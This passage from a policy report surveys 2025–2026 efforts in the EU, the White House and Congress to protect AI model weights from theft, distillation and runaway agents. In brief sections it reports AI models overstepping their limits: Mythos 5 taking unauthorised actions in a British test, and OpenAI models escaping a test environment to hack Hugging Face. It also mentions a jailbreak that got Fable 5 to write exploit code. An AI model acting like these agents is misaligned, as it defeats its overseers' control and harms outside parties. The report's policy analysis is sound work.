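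Companies mostly objected to other parts of the code. Some respondents thought the reports on each model were onerous, and the drafters relaxed one of the requirements. Some in industry also resisted giving outside evaluators so much access to models. That objection does bear on security, because each evaluator with deep access is another person who could leak something. The final code addresses this risk by requiring evaluators to have their own security procedures.

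Meta refused to sign the code, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025), and argued that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The company said it supported AI safety but objected to the rest of the code, according to The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*.

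By September 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories, down from 26 in August 2025. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, with xAI listed separately. Most of the leading Western developers were on the list, but Zhipu, which had signed in Seoul, and DeepSeek were not.

The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, while developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission could not demand information, inspect models or order a recall until 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). As of December 2026, it has had these powers for only four months, so it is too early to know what level of security it will accept as adequate.

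### Why the EU has a duty and Britain does not

The EU already had a law in progress when frontier AI became a political concern. The Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and legislators added rules for general-purpose models during the 2023 negotiations. The security duty is one short clause among many, so nobody had to win a separate vote on whether AI developers should guard their model weights. Advocates in Washington and Sacramento have struggled to get such a vote. The experts who wrote the EU's code of practice then only had to decide what the duty meant.

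In Britain, Rishi Sunak's government, which held the 2023 summit, said it would not rush to regulate AI. Before the 2024 election, Labour promised binding regulation of the handful of companies that build the most powerful models, but by late 2026 it had not introduced a bill. Burnham has indicated that he wants international principles before a British AI bill.

His government may also worry about losing the cooperation of AI developers. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, described the institute as keeping Britain in touch with developments in the United States and China, but in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow. Its tests depend on developers' cooperation, and a company that faced British penalties might share less. The EU can take that risk more easily, because few developers would give up a market of about 450 million people. The argument for caution has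 a weakness, though, because Britain could set rules for at least one frontier developer, Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London and would find it very hard to leave.

Britain has done better than the Commission at hiring experts. In a statement published with the code, its chairs praised the British institute, "which does not even have regulation to enforce", for recruiting from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by offering higher pay and using faster procedures. They wanted the Commission to copy these methods and supported expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff. The office needs experts to enforce the security duty because the code lets each developer set its own goal and choose alternative defences, and only an expert could judge whether those defences would prevent theft.

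## The 2026 executive order after Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, before European officials could enforce the AI Act's security duty, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous for general release. A group of outsiders reportedly began using it the same day. Advocates in Washington then asked the White House to help protect such models from theft. President Trump's executive order of 2 June mentioned theft once but did not assign any agency to prevent it.

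### The contractor's login

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), dated 7 April, described Claude Mythos Preview as the company's most capable model so far. The model was unusually good at finding software flaws. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that Anthropic used it to find a 27-year-old vulnerability in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and that Mozilla used it to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox. Through a scheme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave about 40 companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, access to the model so that they could repair their systems first.

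Most earlier warnings about stolen weights were about models that did not exist yet. Now Anthropic had a model that it would not sell to the public, and anyone who copied the weights could use it without restrictions. Some people doubted the danger. Sam Altman of OpenAI called Anthropic's publicity "fear-based marketing".

On 21 April, Bloomberg reported that a handful of people in a private online chat had been using Mythos Preview since the day of the announcement. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor and had a login. The group guessed the model's online location, helped by information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training startup. Bloomberg saw screenshots and a live demonstration. Its source said the group had not used the model for hacking.

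Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments", and said it had no indication that the activity had gone beyond the vendor or affected its own systems, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

Nobody reported a theft of weights, so Anthropic could still cut off the group's access. The episode was a failure of access control that began with someone who had a legitimate login. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* blamed reliance on vendors' systems, rather than technical controls, to restrict a dangerous model.

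David Lindner, security chief at the software company Contrast Security, thought a leak was almost inevitable because thousands of people at the 40 companies probably had access. He also said that if a random chat group could get in, China already had. The chat group's success suggests that getting in was not very hard, but it is not evidence that Chinese spies got in.

### What IAPS asked for in May

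The White House was already considering a response when Rosen and Covino published their memo for IAPS in May. They wrote that most frontier companies' security left them vulnerable to highly capable states and criminals, and made three requests about protecting models:

- The White House, with the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and CAISI, should speed up technical standards for high-security AI data centres. Research on confidential computing and tamper-resistant hardware should come first.
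- The same agencies should work with industry on a small pilot of secure inference, meaning a protected facility that runs finished models, to find out whether advanced defences are practical and what they cost.
- The NSA should extend its existing partnerships with industry to AI developers and the data centres that hold their weights, and help them detect and analyse threats. Companies would choose whether to take part.

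These three measures are mild for a problem described as so serious, because a developer with poor security could decline all of them. But the White House could order them without Congress, and the pilot would produce cost figures that anyone writing a stricter rule would need.

Rosen and Covino also pointed to a gap in the government's testing of AI models. Companies usually use their best models internally before releasing them, and never release some of them. The existing agreements with CAISI seemed to cover only models intended for release. Thieves would have strong reasons to steal the internal models, so officials could be unaware of the model that most needed protection.

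### How the order deals with theft

Trump was due to sign a broader version of Executive Order 14409 on 21 May but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects". He had reportedly heard objections from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and others in the technology industry (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). Under the original draft, the government would have asked developers for access to certain models up to 90 days before release (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The version Trump signed on 2 June cut this to 30 days.

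*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) mentions theft in its opening statement of policy, under which the United States will "protect American ingenuity and intellectual property from exploitation and theft by adversaries". The sections that assign work to agencies cover other subjects.

Section 2 covers the defense of military and civilian government systems against AI-assisted attacks. It also creates a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, where companies and agencies can coordinate the search for software flaws and the release of fixes. Under Section 3, the NSA's director uses classified tests to help decide which models are capable enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then let the government use those models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. Section 4 directs prosecutors to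 prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers.

A few of these provisions could indirectly help protect weights. AI developers run much of the same software as other organizations, so fixes from the clearinghouse would make their networks more secure too. Section 4 would treat a thief who used AI agents to break into a developer's systems as a priority, but not one who bribed an employee.

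The order's closest provision to a lab security rule requires suitable protection for models against hackers, insiders and leaks while the government has early access to them. The Congressional Research Service warned that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems could itself attract attackers.

The order also says that section 3 does not authorise compulsory licences or approval for new models. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Sacks secured this limit because he thought licensing would let the biggest developers shape the rules in their favour. The limit does not exclude a rule on how companies store weights, since that would not be a licence to release a model, but the order does not create such a rule. Its treatment of theft counts as a "mention" on the five-step measure.

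Amodei wrote in June that the order moved "incrementally" towards a greater role for government. He had defended transparency laws as the right policy for earlier models, whose risks were still unclear. He now wanted AI regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft.

### IAPS's requests beside the results

Three days after the order, Trump signed NSPM-11, the national security memorandum that offered developers voluntary help with security. The Congressional Research Service treats it as a companion to the order, so the table lists both alongside the IAPS memo.

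| IAPS's request | Executive Order 14409 | Memorandum of 5 June |
|---|---|---|
| Standards for high-security AI data centres | None | A plan for the government's own high-security computing facilities |
| Small secure inference pilot | None | None, though it plans a test range for national security uses |
| NSA partnerships with developers and data centres | NSA judges models' hacking skills | Partnerships with willing companies, through the NSA centre IAPS had named |
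| More intelligence on foreign AI, with agreed warning signs | None | More collection and analysis, without the warning signs |
| A hub for information on AI risks, under the director of national intelligence | A clearinghouse for software flaws, under the Treasury | Threat intelligence for partner companies |
| AI tools to defend government networks and infrastructure | Adopted in broad terms | None specific |
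| Government testing of models that companies keep for internal use | Voluntary access, timed to a model's release | None |
| A reserve of outside experts for AI emergencies | None, but more hiring of security specialists | A reserve of AI experts from outside government |
| At least $84 million a year for CAISI, and a law establishing it | None | None |

The order included none of the three measures requested for protecting models. The memorandum included the third, almost as IAPS had written it. This similarity is weak evidence that IAPS influenced the memorandum, because Anthropic and others had wanted similar help since early 2025, and the president's signature came only weeks after the IAPS memo. The reserve of experts matches IAPS's proposal more closely in its details, but it has little to do with theft.

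In the memorandum, the White House told agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, for example by limiting what the military can do with a model. Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year for reasons that include sharing threat intelligence, so a developer out of favour with the Pentagon could still receive intelligence about spies if an agency head allowed it.

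### The export letter to Anthropic

The administration imposed a licence requirement on one company within ten days of signing an order that disclaimed licensing. On 9 June Anthropic had released two versions of a new model. Fable 5, for the public, had strong safeguards, and Mythos 5, for trusted partners in Project Glasswing, had fewer.

On 12 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote to Amodei that Anthropic now needed a licence to export either model. Under American export law, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country, so the letter covered foreign users everywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic cut off all users to make sure it complied, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company later explained in *Redeploying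 Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

The dispute began when Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, reported that its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets around a model's safeguards. They used it to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws and write code to exploit one of them.

Sacks and Anthropic disagreed sharply about how serious the jailbreak was. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), Sacks said that it gave users "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that every model it tested could produce the same exploit, including its small and much weaker Haiku 4.5. If that is right, withdrawing Fable 5 did not stop attackers from producing the exploit. An official gave Axios a broader reason, saying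 the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences.

The controls lasted 18 days. On 26 June Lutnick allowed approved organisations and Anthropic's foreign staff to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June he withdrew the remaining controls. In between, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and said it blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time.

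### Guarding weights, or preventing misuse?

The letter can be read as an attempt to treat weights as a controlled asset, since it named the models themselves and covered "sending or taking" them abroad. When Lutnick eased the controls, he said his department had assessed "diversion risks", the usual term for the risk that a controlled product will reach the wrong buyer. Rozenshtein thought weights fit export law better than any other part of an AI system because they are the technology itself.

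But both the complaint and the remedy concerned what users could get Fable 5 to do. Anthropic's fix was a classifier that runs alongside the model on the company's servers. It did not make the weights harder to steal, and a spy who copied them would not get the classifier, so a stolen copy would be no safer than before.

The way Lutnick lifted the controls also suggests that Commerce was deciding who could use the models, and with which safeguards. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Commerce's letter of 26 June released Mythos 5 to a list of approved users but left Fable 5 restricted. The two share the same underlying model, so Commerce would have had little reason to treat them differently if it had been guarding the weights.

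In May 2025, the Trump administration had also rescinded a more direct tool, a Biden rule that put model weights on the export control list. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* found that the Commerce Department instead relied partly on a provision about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, although the letter applied to foreigners from every country.

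The essay doubted that ordinary use of a chatbot is an export. Someone who sends a question to Fable 5 receives an answer, not the weights or the source code. Commerce could reply that the risk of distillation makes access equivalent to handing over the model. But a skilled person can also partly reconstruct source code from finished software, and export rules do not treat giving a copy of that software to a foreigner in the United States as an export. One company sued over the letter on 23 June.

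The law is clearer about staff. Letting a foreign employee handle the weights directly probably counts as a release of technology. Commerce could therefore require a licence for that access, and might attach conditions such as vetting or monitoring. That would be an enforceable security requirement without a new act of Congress, but a narrow one, because licensing would not stop hackers. Rozenshtein warned that a control on weights could shut out researchers needed to fix the problems that worried the government, and make it hard for American developers to hire the foreign talent they depend on.

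The episode was therefore mainly a response to feared misuse. It showed that the administration would quickly use its legal powers against a frontier developer when it thought the danger was immediate. The administration has shown no such urgency about weak protection of weights, perhaps because officials can see a demonstrated jailbreak but may not detect a successful theft.

It may also make companies more careful about what they tell the government, since a research finding led to the loss of a product within days of its release. Anthropic responded by offering officials earlier access to its most advanced models, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks and joint research on security. It also said it would work towards a voluntary shared standard for security and testing. Like the statement of 12 June, the announcement called for legislation so that any future intervention would follow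 a known procedure.

### IFP tries again in August

Neither the order nor the export letter had dealt with the theft of model weights, so IFP asked for action again in August. Its report responded to a July letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers asked the government to help build the means to slow automated AI research. The nineteenth of the report's 23 recommendations was about weights.

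IFP wanted the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies, CAISI and research centres such as RAND to agree on guidelines that would help companies reach SL4 or SL5, the levels meant to stop state attackers. The law already required part of this, because in December 2025 Congress had ordered the NSA to write guidance on theft by foreign states.

The same agencies would build a prototype computing cluster at SL4 or SL5. IFP had proposed a Pentagon cluster at SL4 in 2025 and now added two uses for the facility. A company could move a model's weights there if the model turned out to be extremely sensitive. Testers could also use the cluster to study models that might try to escape, which IFP suggested after an unreleased OpenAI model attacked the AI company Hugging Face on its own. Developers, chipmakers or cloud companies could donate the hardware for a first version, which RAND expected to cost $37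 million to $50 million.

Moving the weights to an emergency refuge protects them from later theft, but a spy may already have copied them from the company's servers. The plan would work best if the company and the government agreed on a trigger before anyone knew the result of the training run.

IFP wanted to protect weights mainly to preserve the American lead over China, which it estimated at about eight months. It thought tighter controls on chips and less distillation might extend the lead to more than two years in the best case, but that China could quickly erase it by stealing weights. Like Aschenbrenner, it thought a model able to automate AI research would be an especially valuable target.

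IFP's 2025 advice was to give developers faster permits in return for strong security. In August 2026 IFP again proposed special zones with faster permits, but developers would earn them mainly by providing benefits to local communities, such as payments, school funding and apprenticeships. Security was one of the things federal agencies would consider when they chose sites. By then most Americans told pollsters that they opposed having an AI data centre nearby, so IFP had good reason to use faster permits to win local support. But faster permits can secure only so many concessions from developers, and lab security was no longer the main one.

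### Anthropic delays a training run

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the delay was mainly to improve "the security guarding its model weights and the quality of its alignment", meaning how reliably the model behaves as people intend. Amodei said no incident, or credible suspicion of one, had prompted the delay.

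The November delay, which was partly about the risk of theft, was separate from a pause earlier in the year. Anthropic had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of model misbehaviour reported in July, including one in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a British security test (Nolan, 2026).

The decision counts against the argument that competition stops developers from investing in security. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and Anthropic accepted that anyway. But Anthropic was in an unusually strong position to do so because it had just raised $81 billion in the largest stock market flotation on record. A company struggling to catch up would find the same choice much harder.

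Amodei also admitted that Anthropic's security in the autumn did not meet the standard it wanted for its next model. In six weeks, a lab can remove people's access, add monitoring or finish work already under way, but it cannot build a facility that could resist a leading spy agency. The expert who spoke to Gladstone in 2025 thought reaching SL4 would take at least 18 months.

In the same essay, Amodei called for legislation, including compulsory testing, which some bills in Congress already proposed. He also wanted evaluators inside AI companies, with "employee-like access", to check their safety practices, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026).

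His position on security had become stricter since the summer. In June he wanted the law to require strong protection of weights, but he would have let the government block a model only for dangers involving cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control or automated AI research, not for poor security. In November he proposed blocking the training or release of models above certain levels of capability unless safety and security had improved to match. Under that proposal, a developer with badly guarded weights could lose permission to train its next model, a penalty that no American law provided for in December 2026.

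## Congress in 2026: stolen weights, copied outputs and escaped agents

Members of Congress introduced several AI security bills in 2026, but most dealt with dangers other than the theft of model weights. None would have required every frontier developer to guard its weights better. The closest were two Senate bills that would require some of the Pentagon's AI suppliers to report thefts and security weaknesses.

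The phrase "AI security" covered at least four problems. If a developer built a model that was very good at breaking into computers, a spy could copy its weights. A foreign rival could buy access through false accounts and train its own model on the answers, a practice called distillation. A customer could use the model to attack a hospital. The model itself could get out of a test environment and attack somebody without being told to. A defence against one of these dangers may do nothing about another. Checking customers' identities, for example, hinders the rival and the criminal customer, but not a spy who has bribed an engineer.

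### Reporting theft to the Pentagon

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, introduced the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) as S. 4656 on 2 June, the day Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The bill would add a reporting clause to the Pentagon's contracts with companies that develop or provide frontier models. A contractor would have to send the department a first report within 72 hours of discovering a theft of weights or unauthorised access to them. The same deadline would apply to poisoned training data, attacks through suppliers and foreign attempts to reach the contractor's secrets through insiders. The contractor would have seven days to report worrying model behaviour and many other security flaws.

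The Pentagon would pass these reports to the National Security Agency's AI Security Center, among others, and notify the armed services committees within a week. This would give officials evidence about attacks on developers that they now get only if a company volunteers it or an intelligence agency finds it.

This duty is much broader than the ones in California, New York and Illinois, where a developer has to report stolen weights only if the theft causes death or injury. S. 4656 would require a report whenever a contractor had credible evidence of an attempted theft, or of a serious weakness that could allow one. A contractor that found the kind of flaw William Saunders described at OpenAI would have to tell the Pentagon even if no engineer had ever exploited it.

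The clause also covers any model the contractor develops, whether or not the Pentagon buys it. That would include the unreleased internal models that thieves may want most, which the contract rules in section 1513 of the previous year's defence law would probably not cover.

S. 4656 would not require contractors to install the monitoring that would reveal a theft, so a careless company would notice fewer thefts and report fewer. The reporting section sets no minimum level of protection and no fine, although a company that ignored the clause would breach its contract. On the five-step measure, this is the weaker form of a duty to disclose, in which only officials see the reports.

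The rest of S. 4656 is more contentious. It would bar the Pentagon from using AI to select nuclear targets, and restrict autonomous weapons and the use of AI to track Americans. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was over autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, so a senator who sided with the department would have reason to oppose the whole bill, even if they thought its section on theft was sensible.

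In October Gillibrand and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, proposed a narrower bill, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act. As Vincent (2026) reported in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, it would apply to companies with Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million. They would have to describe their security measures and who has access to their model weights, and certify at least every 90 days that the information was still accurate. The bill keeps the 72-hour deadline for theft and the seven-day deadline for vulnerabilities and worrying behaviour. Banks said adversaries were working to "exploit any weak link", and that the Pentagon needed to see more to stop insider threats.

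This bill would require a small group of companies to tell the government how they protect their model weights, as Biden's executive order required of developers in 2023. Because the new requirement would be in a statute, a new president could not simply revoke it. The Pentagon would also have more influence over the companies than the Commerce Department had, because it is their customer. If a company reported that 400 employees could copy its weights, officials could ask it to reduce that number before they renewed its contract.

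The security guidance in the Banks-Gillibrand bill would be voluntary, which makes it weaker than the binding practices in section 1513. The bill could still work well with section 1513, since the reports would help officials check whether contractors were following those practices.

Some leading developers might fall outside both bills. Vincent noted that in May the Pentagon announced AI agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, but not Anthropic. Anthropic may therefore have no contract to which officials could add a reporting duty.

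### The defence bill for 2027

The defence bill is the obvious place for either Senate proposal, because Congress passes one every year and the armed services committees write it. The Senate committee reported its version for fiscal 2027, *Senate Bill 4784* (U.S. Senate, 2026), on 15 June. By mid-October the full House had passed its version, while the Senate text was still the one its committee had approved, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026).

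Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), of the Institute for Law & AI, reviewed the drafts in July in *The NDAA* and highlighted provisions on autonomous weapons, AI procurement and adversaries' AI capabilities. They did not single out the theft of American models, though procurement rules could include terms on protecting weights. On 22 October the Center for American Progress, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, was still urging Congress to use the bill to protect safety, ethics and the Pentagon's legal obligations when the military uses AI.

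If the final law adds nothing on theft, section 1513 will remain Congress's strongest measure on lab security, and its effect depends on the Defense Department, which may not want to use it. Basumallik and colleagues pointed out that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy of 9 January said that "speed wins". They expected that Congress might have to check persistently that the department was weighing security properly against speed.

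### Copying a model through its answers

The White House and Congress responded faster to distillation. In July, a senior White House official accused the Chinese developer Moonshot AI of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3 (Johnson, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*, 2026). The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued a memorandum on distillation, and House members proposed the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, H.R. 8283.

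IAPS assessed the memorandum and the bill together and concluded that the government had begun to act but that gaps remained. It recommended further steps by both the executive branch and Congress. The bill had still not passed by mid-November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026), an opinion piece in a student magazine, urged Congress to approve it. Hansen also wanted the government to put the Chinese developers on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to the organisations named on it. This would punish the developers for copying without requiring American companies to change their defences.

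In October, Representatives Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, and George Whitesides, a California Democrat, announced a second bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act. According to *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026), NIST would write voluntary standards for preventing distillation by organisations from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The bill would also set up a roundtable of government and industry to develop voluntary standards for using AI to defend critical infrastructure.

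NIST would first have to define a distillation attack, which is difficult because developers of open models also learn from each other's work in ways that have helped the field. American companies are also in an awkward position, because they want protection from rivals who train on their models' answers while writers, artists and news organisations are suing them for training on copyrighted work without permission.

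Harrigan made an economic case for the bill. He thought China might prefer to stay six to 12 months behind and copy American models for, by his own estimate, "5 to 10%" of what they cost, then overtake if American companies ran out of money. At that rate, a rival could copy the benefits of $1 billion of research for $50 million to $100 million.

The AI Cyber Defense Act would do little for lab security. It would add to the advice on distillation that the NSA, CISA and the FBI published in September, while the guidance on theft that section 6601 required has apparently yet to appear. A rival can distil a model only by querying it, so it can't distil an unreleased model unless someone gives it access, but a thief who reaches the weights can take the whole model even before release.

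Curbing distillation could make weights a more attractive target for theft. A foreign developer that can cheaply copy a public model has less reason to risk using a spy, but if distillation were blocked, theft would be one of the remaining ways to catch up quickly. Distillation still costs developers a great deal and gives away abilities they meant to control, so this risk is a reason to work on both problems together rather than to tolerate distillation.

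Distillation has an advantage over weight theft as a political issue because officials can point to named companies and specific models, whereas no public case yet involves a foreign state stealing a frontier model's weights. In November a joint report published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rested on abilities extracted from American models. The main risk it identified was that American businesses were coming to depend on cheap Chinese models, as small telephone companies once depended on equipment from Huawei and ZTE. It recommended penalising illicit extraction, sharing threat information and strengthening defences. If agencies interpreted the recommendation on sharing threat information broadly, developers might get the warnings about spies that they have wanted since 2025.

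### Testing models and stopping runaway agents

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment during an internal evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. IAPS called it the first known case of an AI system choosing a target and carrying out a whole attack against its developer's intentions, and urged Congress to question the entire industry. Members responded with a series of bills on controlling AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision.

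The best-known bill is the AI Kill Switch Act, which Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced within days of OpenAI's admission. It would require developers of the most powerful models to have a way to shut them down, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported that a company without a kill switch could owe up to $2 million a day, and one that defied a shutdown order up to $20 million a day. CISA would decide which companies, models and incidents the rules covered.

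Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) praised the bill as a "commonsense safeguard", and the Alliance for Secure AI, another campaign group, said it would close a gap in the law. But a shutdown order could not stop a stolen copy, so the bill's purpose is also a good reason for its sponsors to require better protection of weights. They could start with the register of copies in the EU's code of practice.

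The FRONTIER Act was already before the House when the incident happened. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted a committee to vote on it in September and to add language on containment, according to *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). Such language could be more useful to lab security than a kill switch, depending on its wording. A rule that made developers limit and log all traffic leaving a test environment would hamper both an escaping agent and a hacker trying to copy a large weight file from the same machines. It would not protect another copy of the weights that the company kept on a less secure network.

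Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, proposed the Stop Rogue AI Act in early September. The bill would give NIST a year to write standards for using agents securely, including tamper-proof records of what agents do and a continuous inventory of them. *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) reported that the standards would be voluntary for most organisations, but that the bill would push companies bidding for federal contracts to meet them. The Alliance for Secure AI, the AI Policy Network and security companies such as Palo Alto Networks supported it. A frontier developer that kept such records of its own agents might catch one moving model weights somewhere it shouldn't.

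A bill from Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, would have the Federal Trade Commission create independent bodies to vet companies that sell AI agents and assess their security practices. Most frontier developers sell agents, so assessors could in principle look at how these companies store model weights. The assessors might equally assess only the product's safety, since that is what customers would care about.

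Two weeks after the Stop Rogue AI Act, Gottheimer and Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act, which deals mainly with misuse. According to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026), the bill would require developers of the most powerful models to give the NSA full access before release, so the agency could test whether the models would help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The bill directly challenged the White House, because Executive Order 14409 had made such testing voluntary.

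Officials could use compulsory testing to learn which models were most worth protecting. But a developer with dangerously weak security could pass, because the tests measure what a model can do, not how easily someone could steal it. A company that kept a powerful model for its own research would not have to test it until it decided to release it, so the requirement would not close the gap in testing that Rosen and Covino identified in May.

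The table sorts the bills by the main danger each addresses. None appears to have become law by December 2026.

| Main danger | Bill and supporters in Congress | Duty it would create | Safety groups | Latest reported step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | S. 4656 (Gillibrand) | Pentagon's frontier AI contractors report theft within 72 hours | None reported | Sent to Senate Armed Services Committee, June |
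| Theft of weights | Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act (Banks, Gillibrand) | Large Pentagon AI contractors disclose their security and who can access weights | None reported | Proposed in October |
| Distillation | Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, H.R. 8283 | Measures against the copying of American models | IAPS found gaps | Awaiting passage, November |
| Distillation | AI Cyber Defense Act (Harrigan, Whitesides) | NIST writes voluntary standards | None reported | Announced in October |
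| Misuse | American AI Security Act (Gottheimer, Lawler) | Developers give the NSA access before release | None reported | Introduced in September |
| Escaped agents | AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu, Moran) | Developers can shut models down, and do so when ordered | ARI and Alliance for Secure AI in favour | Introduced in July |
| Escaped agents | FRONTIER Act (Subramanyam seeking changes) | Containment rules, if the House adds his language | None reported | Committee vote sought for September |
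| Escaped agents | Stop Rogue AI Act (Gottheimer, Lawler) | NIST writes standards, voluntary for most | Alliance for Secure AI and AI Policy Network in favour | Introduced in September |
| Escaped agents | Warner's bill on AI agents | Independent bodies vet companies that sell agents | None reported | Introduced by September |

### Did the new worries help lab security?

None of these bills would directly require developers to protect their weights better. The two Senate reporting bills come closest, because a company that has to describe its weaknesses to an important customer has a reason to fix them first. The containment language could also help if it covers the systems where developers keep their weights. The other bills would do little to improve developers' protection against spies, apart from side effects such as better records of what agents do.

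Some evidence suggests that newer problems drew attention away from theft. In 2025 Gottheimer co-sponsored the AI Security Playbook bill. In September 2026 he backed bills on rogue agents and pre-release testing, as well as the China FIREWALL Act, which would keep Chinese open models out of federal agencies. None of these bills includes the playbook's plan for securing developers.

But the new concerns had little to displace. Congress had already reduced the playbook to a short provision ordering guidance in December 2025, months before the Hugging Face incident, and had never come close to passing a general duty to secure weights. The incident may have given advocates a better argument. S. 4656, which predates it, treats a model's attempt to copy its own weights as a kind of reportable theft. Legislators worried about runaway AI and those worried about China can both vote for that, and many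 of the technical defences against the two threats are the same.

The larger obstacle was that Congress passed little AI legislation of any kind. Sabin wrote in September that other AI bills had not gained much traction, and that American officials were pressing the G20 countries to take a hands-off approach to regulation. A theft bill would have met the same resistance even if no other issues had competed with it for attention.

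On 19 November, 26 House members announced an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, an informal group that cannot pass bills. Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, counted seven Republicans among them, a notable number given the White House's opposition to regulation. The caucus plans to promote bipartisan bills, bring in outside experts, and arrange quick briefings for members after AI security incidents. Its founders cited the Hugging Face breach and warned of catastrophic misuse, loss of control, and threats to national security.

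Lab security could fit under any of those headings, and two of the three co-chairs already have bills that touch on it. Moran's kill switch depends on developers keeping control of every copy of a model. Whitesides defended his distillation bill by saying that each month America kept China "from stealing our progress" was a month to build safeguards, an argument that applies at least as well to stolen weights. The third co-chair is Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat. As a modest first step on theft, the caucus could press for a House version of the Banks-Gillibrand bill, which has a sponsor from each party in the Senate.
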